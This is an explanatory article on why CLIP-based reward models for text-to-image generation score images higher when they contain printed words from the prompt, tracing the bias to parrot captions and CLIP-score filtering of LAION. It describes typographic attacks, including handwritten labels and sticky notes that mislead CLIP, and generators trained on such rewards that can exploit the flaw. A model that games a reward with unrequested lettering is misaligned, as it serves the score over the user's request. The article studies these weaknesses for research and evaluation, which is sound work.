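# Visible text in images and the scores of CLIP-based reward models

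## How does a CLIP-based reward model score an image?

A reward model takes a written prompt and a picture that a text-to-image generator made from it, and returns a number that should be higher the better the picture serves the prompt. Developers use these scores to compare generators, pick the best of several pictures, and train generators to produce higher-scoring pictures. Several widely used reward models are built on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 and which measures how well an image and a piece of text match. Many captions in CLIP's training data repeat words printed in their images, so CLIP matches text with words that appear in an image as well as with the things the image depicts. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) calls these "parrot captions". A picture might therefore score well because it contains the words of the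 prompt, even if it doesn't show what the prompt describes.

A reward model might score three pictures against the prompt "a cat". The plain picture is a good picture of a cat. The labelled picture is the same one with the word CAT printed across it. The poor labelled picture also has the word CAT, but the animal is smeared and has a leg in the wrong place. Someone who typed "a cat" would most likely choose the plain picture and reject the poor one. A model that counts the printed word as part of the match could rank them differently. If the labelled picture scores higher than the plain one, the word alone has raised the score, because the pictures are otherwise identical. If the poor labelled picture scores higher than the plain one, the word has outweighed the bad drawing, which is a much worse error. Whether either can happen depends on how the model computes the score.

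### Two encoders and one training task

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) of the same length, so a program can compare any image with any sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained both networks from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. To cover many subjects, they searched for captions containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. The text encoder works on lower-cased text, so the prompts "a cat" and "A CAT" give the same vector, but the image encoder processes letters in an image as shapes, like everything else in the image.

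The training task is a matching game. The program draws a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption, N × N values in all. N of these belong to true pairs, and the other N² − N to mismatched ones. Training adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs come out more similar and the mismatched ones less. For image i with vector vᵢ and caption j with vector cⱼ, the model's probability that the caption belongs to the image is

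p(caption j | image i) = exp(T · cos(vᵢ, cⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(T · cos(vᵢ, cₖ))

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and T is a number, the temperature, that the model learns along with everything else. (Some papers write the same quantity as a division by τ, with T = 1/τ.) The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true caption. A matching loss asks the reverse, which image belongs to a given caption, and training minimises the mean of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. They also capped T at 100, because larger values made training unstable.

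This is called contrastive training. The model learns by comparing right and wrong pairings, and never has to produce a caption. Radford and colleagues first tried a model that predicted captions word by word. It learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, a standard photo collection, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words a caption contained. Training the simpler model on the contrastive task instead made it a further four times more efficient.

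CLIP's training loss falls whenever the model better distinguishes an image's true caption from the other 32,767 in the batch, regardless of which features it uses. It can match a caption about a cat to an image using the cat's outline, a food bowl or, if enough training captions mention words shown in their images, the word CAT on a poster. Radford and colleagues listed optical character recognition among the tasks CLIP learned during training, although it was not an explicit training task.

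### Cosine similarity and CLIPScore

The similarity in the formula is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, their inner product divided by their lengths:

cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (‖c‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this quantity into a metric:

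CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 changes the scale of the scores but not their order. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine in their data, and the values generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches them over the range from 0 to 1. Many papers skip the scaling and report the raw cosine as CLIPScore or CLIP, so a "CLIPScore" near 0.3 in a recent results table is probably unscaled.

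Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to judge which caption best fits a given image. On a set of expert ratings of photo captions, it agreed with people better than older metrics that compare a caption with several human-written ones. In work on image generation, the prompt stays fixed and the images vary instead. Suppose the three cat pictures have invented cosines of 0.27 for the plain picture, 0.29 for the labelled one and 0.28 for the poor labelled one. Their CLIPScores are then 0.675, 0.725 and 0.70, so the plain picture ranks last.

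The score uses only one vector to represent the image. In the version that Hessel and colleagues used, the encoder shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels, cuts it into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and outputs 512 numbers. The animal, background, drawing quality and lettering all affect these same numbers, and the formula has no separate term for any of them. The vector captures fairly well which things are present, but it captures their arrangement poorly. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on captions from FOIL, a dataset for which Shekhar and co-authors had swapped a single noun phrase in a true caption for a wrong one ("bicycle" for "motorcycle", say). CLIPScore rated the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on pairs of captions that described the same things in different relations.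 It chose correctly 55.4% of the time on Winoground, one such test, and 48.9% of the time on a test of spatial positions, while guessing would give 50% on either. The score seems to depend more on which things match the caption than on how they are arranged, so a printed word that names the right thing may well raise it.

### From similarity to preference

Plain CLIP knows nothing about what people like. To make a preference model, researchers show people two images for one prompt, record which they choose, and train CLIP further until its scores predict the choices. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, did this with choices that users made in a public web application, and named the result PickScore. Its score for prompt x and image y is CLIP's similarity times CLIP's learned temperature:

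s(x, y) = E_text(x) · E_image(y) · T

Here E_text and E_image are the two encoders. The probability that image 1 beats image 2 is a softmax over the two scores:

p(1 beats 2) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Training raises the probability of the image the user chose, or moves both probabilities towards one half if the user declared a tie. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two images' scores, so a single score means little by itself. The model learns to rank images for the same prompt.

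The temperature T turns small differences in cosine into large differences in the probability that one image beats another. With T at 100, the invented cosines of 0.27, 0.29 and 0.28 become scores of 27, 29 and 28. The labelled cat then beats the plain cat with a probability of 88%, although their cosines differ by only 0.02, and the poor labelled cat beats the plain cat with a probability of 73%.

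Real scores are just as close together. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) presents a second model of this type, HPSv2, which uses the same softmax over two scores. The paper reports HPSv2's output as the similarity times 100. In its ranking of some twenty generators on animation prompts, average scores range from 23.34 for GLIDE to 28.24 for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, with Stable Diffusion v1.4 at 27.26. If a printed word raised the cosine by 0.01, it would add one point to the score, which is about the gap between Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the top-ranked generator.

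Preference training also uses little compute compared with the pretraining before it. Kirstain and colleagues trained for 4,000 steps with a batch size of 128, which took less than an hour on eight GPUs. Wu and colleagues used the same number of steps and batch size, and kept the early layers of both encoders frozen. Users' choices could in principle teach a model to discount stray lettering, but they adjust a network that has already learned how to match images with text.

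### Which reward models rest on CLIP

PickScore and HPSv2 both start from ViT-H/14, a larger model from the OpenCLIP project, rather than from OpenAI's own weights. OpenCLIP trains CLIP models on public data and releases them. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) describes OpenCLIP models trained on up to two billion image-caption pairs from LAION, a public collection of web data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* points out that the two-billion set was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP, so pairs that OpenAI's model scored as good matches were more likely to be included.

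Two other common reward models use different base models. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *ImageReward* on BLIP, another model pre-trained on images and text. ImageReward combines image and text features through cross-attention, a mechanism that relates pieces of the prompt to parts of the image, rather than comparing two finished vectors. A small network then computes the score. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built *HPSv3* on a Qwen vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. Ma and colleagues say the base model is Qwen2-VL-7B, but Su and colleagues say it is Qwen2.5-VL-7B. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each score, so it can represent uncertainty about close calls. Both models learn from pairs through the same logistic function of the score difference as PickScore, but HPSv3 averages that function over the spread of its scores.

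| Reward model | Starts from | How image and prompt meet | Human comparisons in its dataset | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/32 | Cosine of two vectors | None | Hessel and colleagues |
| PickScore | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Cosine times temperature | About 584,000 | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Cosine times temperature | About 798,000 | Wu and colleagues |
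| ImageReward | BLIP | Cross-attention, then a small network | About 137,000 | Xu and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Qwen vision-language model, 7B | Joint processing, then a small network | About 1.17 million | Ma and colleagues |

Only the models in the top three rows are strictly CLIP-based. The newer design predicts people's choices better. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP ViT-H/14 and the Qwen model under the same conditions, the CLIP model agreed with the human choice on 63.5% of the pairs in the HPSv3 test set, and the Qwen model agreed on 76.9%.

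### Training on the scores in 2026

The older models have nevertheless stayed in use, and not only for grading. The simplest way to apply a reward model is best-of-n selection: generate n images for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the generator to raise its average reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. A third method leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which an image starts. Because the scores are differentiable, a program can calculate how to change the noise to raise the score. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) did this with a weighted sum of HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP.

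Generators are still trained on CLIP-based scores in 2026, so a quirk in a scoring model from 2023 can affect what they learn. In *MEND*, Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in separate runs, each with one reward. A hundred updates on PickScore raised the average PickScore from 20.58 to 24.03. Between two images, a gap that large would mean a predicted win rate of about 97%. Training on HPSv2.1, a later release of HPSv2, raised that score from 0.207 to 0.360, and training on CLIPScore raised the cosine from 0.239 to 0.314. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) also used CLIP, HPSv2.1 and PickScore as rewards one at a time. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion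 parameters, on PickScore, and compared their method with an existing one that adds up PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) optimises CLIPScore or PickScore while the image is being generated.

### When should lettering raise the score?

A higher score for visible text is not always a mistake. It depends on the prompt, and prompts fall into three kinds.

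- **Text is requested.** For "a birthday cake with the words HAPPY BIRTHDAY", a cake that bears those words should beat a bare cake. The score ought to rise, though only if the spelling is right.
- **Text is natural to the scene.** "A bakery on a rainy street" asks for no words, but bakeries have signs. A legible BAKERY over the door may make the picture more convincing, and a street without signs would be acceptable too. A modest rise is hard to object to, while a sign of malformed letters should lower the score.
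- **Text is unrequested.** For "a cat", the word CAT adds nothing the user asked for. If the score rises here, the model is rewarding a caption in place of a better cat.

The scoring formula doesn't distinguish a request for letters from a request for a thing. The prompt enters only as a vector, so the model can treat "the words HAPPY BIRTHDAY" and "a cat" differently only as far as their vectors encode that distinction. Preference data may not help much with requests for letters, because Wu and colleagues list logo and graphic design among the subjects overlooked in their prompts, and those are where people most often want words. Liang and colleagues handled requested text with a separate reward that checks the lettering by character recognition.

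Sorting prompts also takes judgement. Ban, Hsu and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 user prompts by how much room they leave for additions of any kind, not only text. It labelled 3,140 strict, 4,443 neutral and 2,405 open, and failed on the other 12. Its three-way labels matched those of human readers on 311 of a sample of 400 other prompts. One of their examples of an open prompt is "cat in red moccasins", where the user would presumably welcome a rug or a fireplace but would be much less likely to welcome the word CAT.

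## Where did CLIP learn to match words in images with captions?

Shops usually caption a photograph of a novel's cover with the title and author, which are also printed on the cover. During training, CLIP has to pick the right caption for such a photograph, and the printed words are the best clue available.

The four captions below come from LAION-2B, the set of two billion image-caption pairs used to train the OpenCLIP model that PickScore and HPSv2 are both based on. Suppose these captions and their images make up a whole training batch.

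| Image | Caption | Caption words also printed in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Book cover | Nobody Knows But You by Anica Mrose Rissi | All but "by" |
| Book cover | Wine Sense: The Art of Appreciating Wine by Steve Shipley | All |
| Book cover | Enriching our Vision of Reality de Alister Mcgrath | All but "de" |
| Concert poster | Bon Jovi Poster from Arco Arena on 15 Mar 93: 11 x 17 | Bon, Jovi, Arco, Arena, 15 |

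An encoder that recognises objects but not letters can tell the poster from the books but can't tell the books apart. Each cover fits all three book captions equally well, so the true caption gets a probability of one third and a loss of ln 3, about 1.10. The poster's loss is close to zero, so the average over the batch is 0.82, compared with 1.39 for pure guessing. If the encoder also registers the printed words, even a small effect on the scores lowers the loss. Suppose each cover's cosine similarity to its true caption is 0.05 higher than to the other two book captions. At a temperature of 100, the true caption becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as either of the others. Its probability rises to about 99% and the average loss falls to about 0.01.

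The gain from reading text is larger in a batch of CLIP's real size. If 1,000 of the 32,768 images were book covers, recognising that an image shows a book would lower its loss from 10.4 (the natural logarithm of 32,768) to 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000). Cover art would remove some of the remaining loss, since a wineglass suggests a book about wine, but the title would remove more because it is close to unique. The word "Shipley" alone separates the wine book from nearly everything else in the batch, and the encoder needs only a rough impression of its letters unless another caption contains a similar word.

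Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, measured this effect on the loss. They trained CLIP models at Apple on 1.1 billion pairs from outside LAION, about 40% of which had text in the image. They then compared the losses on 100 batches drawn from the full data and 100 batches of text-free images. For models trained on the full data, the loss was clearly lower on the batches that included text. The order reversed for a model trained only on text-free images, so the difference depends on what the model has learned to use and is not simply due to text-free images being harder to match.

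Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, inspected 500 LAION pairs by hand. In 20.7% of them, including many book covers, only the printed text connected the image with its caption, so a model had nothing else to use to match them. In another 19.1%, both the text and the depicted things fitted the caption. A further 9.8% had text unrelated to the caption, such as the name of a website, 46.7% had no text, and in the remaining 3.7% the image and caption were unrelated.

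### Counting parrot captions

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues ran DeepSolo, a program that finds and transcribes text in images, on 1.99 billion pictures, nearly all of LAION-2B. For each image and its caption, they calculated the share of the caption's distinct words that also appear in the image. One caption reads "Flute is my super power Tote Bag", and the bag in the picture bears the first five of those seven words, so the share is 5/7, or 71%. Any caption with a share above zero counts as a parrot caption.

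DeepSolo found text in 54.6% of the images, and 15.4% of all caption words also appeared in the image. This exact count misses words that DeepSolo misread, so Lin and colleagues also counted near matches, using the number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another. That raised the share to 30.5%. The looser count may pair different words with similar spellings, so the true share is probably between the two.

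The paper's introduction gives a much higher figure for whole captions, with over 90% sharing at least one word with the image, but the paper's own table contradicts this. It lists 663.6 million images that share a word with their caption, which is 61% of the 1,083.9 million images with text and 33% of all images. The table's figures are the ones to use, and they fit reasonably well with the 40% that Maini and colleagues found by hand. A shared word can still mean little, because the published matching procedure doesn't exclude common words. A caption that shares only "by" or "the" with its image counts as a parrot caption.

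The text came from book covers, posters, advertisements, television screenshots and presentation slides, among other things. When Lin and colleagues sorted the images into 100 groups by appearance, every group contained some with text. Many parrot captions repeated only a few of the words in the image, but a large number repeated nearly all of them. Captions were also more likely to repeat large lettering than small.

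### A filter that favoured printed words

Part of the reason is that the captions in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) come from alt-text, the description that a web page supplies for an image in case it can't be displayed. Screen readers also read alt-text aloud, and search engines use it to index pictures. For a book, a poster or a printed mug, the obvious alt-text is the text written on the object.

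Schuhmann and colleagues also used a CLIP model to select the image-text pairs in LAION-2B. They began with about 50 billion images from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They computed the cosine similarity between each image and its alt-text with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model, and removed English pairs below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26. This discarded around 90% of the images. The remaining 2.32 billion English pairs make up LAION-2B.

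OpenAI's CLIP could already match printed words with captions when it did this filtering, so an image that contained the words of its caption was more likely to pass the threshold. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) also notes that images with text tend to have high CLIP scores. Among the LAION-2B pairs, which had all passed the filter, Lin and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.336 for images with text and 0.322 for images without, and erasing the text lowered the first figure to 0.297. A model that had already learned to match lettering therefore selected the training data for its successors.

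The most direct evidence that the filter matters comes from comparing models trained on differently filtered data. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a competition in which entrants change the training data while the architecture, training code and number of training samples stay fixed. The raw material is CommonPool, a collection of image-caption pairs from the web, not filtered by how well image and caption match. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) later tested models from this project on 1,162 photographs of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock with the note "taxi". The model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

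A ViT-B/16 model trained on the large version of CommonPool without filtering chose the object 88.7% of the time. The same architecture chose it 71.2% of the time when trained on a subset selected by OpenAI's CLIP score, and 79.2% with a LAION-style filter. Stricter selection doesn't always make a model easier to mislead with words, even if cleaner data might improve its reading along with everything else. Accuracy was 91.8% and 91.0% with two other filters, which kept pairs whose captions or images resembled ImageNet's object classes, though these filters favour pictures of objects and so aren't a neutral control. Westerhoff and colleagues concluded that the CLIP-score filter appears to pass on the weakness of the model that computes the score.

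It is less clear whether the weakness grows when a later model is trained on data filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 identified the object in only 40.1% of the sticky-note photographs, while a model of the same architecture trained on LAION-2B did so in 62.5%. By that measure, words affect the later model less. Lin and colleagues found the opposite order with a different test. They printed single words on blank backgrounds and computed the cosine between each picture and its word, which averaged 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. This score covers only matching pairs, so a model whose cosines are generally high also does well on it. The sticky-note test is therefore probably the better guide to how far words outweigh objects.

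The filter can't be the source of the ability either. Lin and colleagues computed the same reading score for a model trained on DataComp's large pool without filtering and got 0.338. Ordinary web captions seem to be enough to teach a model some word matching, and the filter then adds to their effect.

Counts from other collections suggest how much the selection contributes to the number of repeated words. Lin and colleagues ran the same count on Conceptual 12M (CC12M) and Multimodal C4 (MMC4). CC12M's makers cleaned web captions with fixed rules, without a CLIP model, while MMC4's makers used CLIP features to place images in longer texts.

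| Data set | Role of CLIP in building it | Images with text | Caption words found in the image | The same, with near matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | Removed pairs below 0.28 | 54.6% | 15.4% | 30.5% |
| CC12M | None | 37.1% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| MMC4 | Placed images within texts | 50.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

CC12M has fewer images with text than LAION-2B and less than half as many repeated words by the exact count. That fits the account of the filter, although CC12M's cleaning rules could have produced some of the difference. MMC4 has about as many images with text as LAION-2B, and its rates are low largely because its texts are long, so a shared word makes up a smaller part of a paragraph than of a title. Neither comparison isolates the filter's effect, which would require counting parrot captions in the same web data before and after filtering.

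### Training with and without printed words

Statistics about a data set can't prove that parrot captions cause a model to match lettering, so Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B, with the same settings each time. They first compared models trained on random pairs, on pairs with no text in the image, and on pairs with text in every image. They then used only images with text and varied the share of caption words that also appeared in the image. They measured each model's reading score and its accuracy on ImageNet, where the model must pick the right name for a photograph from a list of 1,000.

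| 12 million training pairs from LAION-2B | ImageNet accuracy, ViT-B | ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No text in the images | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Random | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| Text in every image | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Text in every image, none of it in the caption | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| At least 30% of caption words in the image | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| At least 50% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| At least 80% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
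| 100% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

Of the models trained on random, text-free and text-only pairs, the text-only models had the highest reading scores and by far the lowest ImageNet accuracy. The fourth row separates the effect of text in the image from that of a caption repeating it. Every image in that subset contained text, but no caption shared a word with it, and models trained on it came within about a point of the accuracy of those trained on the random subset. Models lost most of their ability to recognise objects only when the captions repeated words from the images.

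In the same experiment on CC12M, a ViT-B model trained on three million pairs had a reading score of 0.096 when the images had no text, 0.127 when the pairs were chosen at random and 0.148 when every image had text. ImageNet accuracy fell from 15.1% to 14.2% and 11.3%. The ResNet-50 models had reading scores of 0.121, 0.186 and 0.220 in the same order. Text in the training images reduced object recognition much less with CC12M than with LAION-2B, as one would expect if CC12M's captions repeat less of that text.

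However, raising the share of repeated caption words from 30% to 100% didn't raise the reading score. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the captions also got shorter, and a model can learn fewer words from short captions, but they didn't test this by holding length constant. They also erased the printed words from each image, measured how far OpenAI's CLIP score fell, and trained on the pairs with the largest drops. This produced better reading than selecting pairs by the share of repeated words.

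The pairs whose CLIP scores fell most when the words shared by image and caption were erased also had the highest original scores. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had an average cosine of 0.380 before the erasure, and a ViT-B model trained on three million of them reached 0.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose score stayed the same or rose had an average cosine of 0.326, and training on them gave 7.9% accuracy. A stricter threshold on the CLIP score would therefore favour some of the pairs that are least useful for learning to recognise objects.

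Text-free subsets probably also contain more photographs of ordinary things and fewer book covers, which could by itself improve ImageNet accuracy. Maini and colleagues controlled for this by adding the text themselves. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet pictures and added one type of pair at a time. When they printed the caption on the picture it belonged to, each million added pairs scored +0.27 on their scale of accuracy gained, about the same as the +0.23 for pictures without text. When they printed the caption on an unrelated picture, so that only the words matched, the score was −0.89, slightly worse than the −0.80 for pairs with a wrong image. They didn't measure reading, but the result is consistent with Lin and colleagues' conclusion that text does little harm to object recognition as long as the picture also shows what the caption describes.

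Lin and colleagues found that training on images with text made BLIP, the model from which ImageReward starts, better at answering questions about text but worse at questions about the scene. They pre-trained BLIP on three million pairs with text in the image, three million random pairs or three million text-free pairs, and then fine-tuned it for several tasks. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, BLIP scored 19.1% after training on images with text, 15.4% after random pairs and 13.7% after text-free pairs. On VQAv2, where most answers depend on the scene, the order was reversed, at 68.9%, 71.1% and 71.2%. Too much text hurt both abilities. Training on pairs whose CLIP score fell by at least 0.3 when all text was removed gave 18.4% on TextVQA, compared with 21.1% for a threshold of 0.2, and only 64.2% on VQAv2. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, the released BLIP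 was itself trained partly on LAION data, so ImageReward's base model very likely learned from parrot captions as well.

### Data sets from 2025

Developers can reduce parrot captions by dropping images with text or by writing new captions. Lin and colleagues released a CLIP model trained on 107 million text-free LAION pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) combines both methods in a LAION subset for training image generators, with new captions in a fixed structure. The researchers scored 39.1 million images for the text in them and sorted the images into ten bands. They kept the lowest band, which had almost no detectable text, and the top four, which had large, clear text. They discarded the bands between, which held mostly scribbles and tiny print. Only 4,017 of the 35.9 million images that passed were in the top four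 bands, so a generator trained on this set would get very few examples of legible text.

The large collections behind newer CLIP-style models haven't moved in that direction. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues used a small vision-language model to look for text in two billion images from MetaCLIP, an open attempt to reproduce OpenAI's private data. They found text in 50.3% of the images, close to the 54.6% in LAION-2B, but didn't check how often the captions repeat it. *SigLIP 2* (2025), which presents Google's family of image and text encoders, still relies on alt-text for its captions. Its training set, WebLI, has 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages, and the filtering it describes is meant to reduce bias related to sensitive attributes.

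Some developers may want more text in their training images. Fan and colleagues trained image encoders without captions, connected them to a language model and asked questions about pictures. Training on the half of MetaCLIP's images that contain text raised the average score on documents, charts and other printed matter from 26.8 to 33.2. Training only on the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents raised it to 40.4, above the 36.1 of a CLIP model trained on the full set with captions. An encoder can evidently learn the shapes of letters from pictures alone, but these encoders have no text vector to compare an image with. CLIP gets one from its captions, and when a caption repeats the words in the image, training moves the vector for the lettering towards the vector for the words.

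## What can CLIP read, and how does it do it?

CLIP reads a word in an image only in the sense that its vector for a picture of the word lies close to its vector for the typed word, or to its vectors for pictures of the thing the word names. It can't transcribe the text. Researchers have measured both kinds of closeness and identified some of the parts of the image encoder that produce them.

### Units that respond to a thing and to its name

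Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied individual neurons near the end of the image encoders in OpenAI's CLIP models, looking for the images that made each neuron's output largest. Some neurons responded to one subject in several forms. OpenAI's example is a "Spider-Man" neuron, which responds to a picture of a spider, to a picture of the word "spider" and to the comic-book character, in costume or drawn. Another responds to the colour yellow and to the printed words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The researchers called these multimodal neurons and found them in CLIP models of every size they examined. Training encourages such neurons because the caption "spider" has the same vector whether the image is a photograph of a spider or a poster showing only the word.

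Other units responded to spelling. One detected the ending "-ing", and its response depended roughly on how many single-letter changes separated a string from the one it responded to most. It also responded to rotated text and to text in different font sizes. Goh and colleagues then made images of many printed words, subtracted the average response to remove what all such images share, and listed each word's nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", which are related in meaning, but also "Francis" and "Pairs", which mostly look similar. The neighbours of "Xbox" included "Nintendo" and "Playstation", as well as "Box" and "Lightbox". The encoder seems to represent a printed word by both its meaning and its spelling.

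CLIP reads some languages better than others. A unit for positive feelings responded to pictures of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although OpenAI had filtered the training data to be English. The models could recognise Arabic, Chinese and Japanese scripts and associate them with a region, but Goh and colleagues found no case of a model connecting a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

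### When the word outweighs the object

In the best-known demonstration, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a handwritten paper label that read "iPod", the technology news site The Decoder reported. OpenAI named this a typographic attack, in which someone places words in an image so that a model judges the image by the words instead of what it depicts.

Goh and colleagues measured how often this works by printing a short text in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The text changed about 7 or 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made the model choose "waste container" for 95.4% of the photographs, "shark" produced "great white shark" for 62.2%, and "meow" produced "Siamese cat" for 46.5%. Without added text, the model classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

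For these three attacks, the researchers used a classifier trained directly on the image encoder's output, so the text encoder played no part. The word "meow" must therefore have moved the image's representation towards those of actual cats, rather than matching the typed name of a class. A printed word might similarly raise a reward model's score for a prompt that doesn't contain it, as long as the meanings are close.

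Westerhoff and colleagues measured the effect more recently and on a larger scale with their sticky-note photographs. They made a clean copy of each photograph by painting over the word in the colour of the note, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. Across 99 CLIP-style models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-2B, chose the object over the word for 98.5% of the clean copies and 74.7% of the photographs with handwriting. When the researchers replaced the handwriting with the same word in a printed font, accuracy fell to 56.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Clean printed lettering is also closer than handwriting to the labelled cat picture.

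### Words on a blank background

A model's score on a sticky-note photograph depends on both how well it reads the word and how well it recognises the object. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* measures reading without an object, by comparing a word on a blank background with its typed form. Lin and colleagues took the 400,000 most frequent strings from LAION-2B's captions, and another 400,000 from the words that captions share with their images, and printed each string in four colour schemes of black, white and grey.

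The averages of 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP come from ViT-B/32 models scoring single caption words against pictures of those words. The standard deviations are 0.030 and 0.042. For OpenAI's model, a word matches a picture of itself about as closely as a LAION-2B image without text matches its caption (0.322). If that model's scores follow a bell curve, about nine in ten of the pictures of words would also pass LAION's filter threshold of 0.28. The CLIP model that Lin and colleagues trained on text-free images averaged only 0.163.

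Longer single words scored higher than shorter ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the tokenizer, which splits typed text into words and word pieces for the text encoder. A longer word may give the encoder more distinctive pieces. Rare words also scored slightly higher than common ones, perhaps because they tend to be longer.

For two-word strings, the scores fell gradually once the text became very long. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP reads a phrase word by word rather than as one unit. The evidence is weak, because a long phrase may also be harder to fit legibly into a small image. Their experiments with erased text led them to suggest, similarly, that CLIP matches printed words with a caption regardless of their order.

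A high average similarity doesn't prove the model can tell one word from another, because pictures of black text on white have a lot in common whatever the words are. Before subtracting the average, Goh and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.98 between the unit responses to pictures of two different words. A better test makes the model choose among many words.

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) tested CLIP on 20,000 real words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. Given a picture of a real word, CLIP picked the right typed word from the 20,000 candidates 76.4% of the time, compared with 61.8% for nonsense strings. From typed text to picture, the figures were 91.5% and 79.2%. Guessing would succeed once in 20,000 tries. The nonsense strings most likely never appeared in CLIP's training images, so CLIP can't rely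 only on a memorised list of words.

### Separate directions for writing and for things

CLIP's success with nonsense strings suggests that it processes spelling partly separately from meaning, but its multimodal neurons suggest that it mixes the two. To examine this, Materzyńska and colleagues looked for parts of CLIP's 512-dimensional vector space that carry one but not the other.

They first confirmed the mixing using only the image encoder, by comparing photographs with pictures of printed class names. A photograph of a playground, for example, should match a picture of the word "playground". The right name came first for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, where guessing would give 0.1%, and for 15.6% of the photographs in Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories. With typed class names and the text encoder, the same model reached 56.7% and 37.3%. The image encoder therefore relates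 pictures of words to pictures of things, though much more loosely than the full model relates pictures to typed text.

To separate them, the researchers trained a matrix W that reduces each 512-number vector to k numbers. They applied the same matrix to images and text, and measured similarity as

cos(Wv, Wc)

where v is the image's vector and c is the text's. A penalty on the size of I − WWᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, kept the rows of W at right angles to each other and of length one. With k = 512, such a matrix only rotates the space and leaves every cosine unchanged. With a smaller k, it keeps some directions and drops the rest.

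To make the training data, the researchers printed a real or nonsense string on a copy of each ImageNet photograph and on a blank image. They trained one matrix to bring the printed strings close to their typed forms. They trained a second to ignore printed text and match each original photograph with both its class name and the copy with text on it. The first matrix worked best with 64 dimensions and the second with 256.

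| Test | Full vector, 512 dimensions | Spelling directions, 64 | Visual directions, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a plain photograph | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Name the object when the photograph has a string printed on it | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Find the typed form of a real word on a blank image | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| The same for a nonsense string | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |
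| Find the typed form of a real word printed on a photograph | 62.6% | 90.3% | 0.2% |

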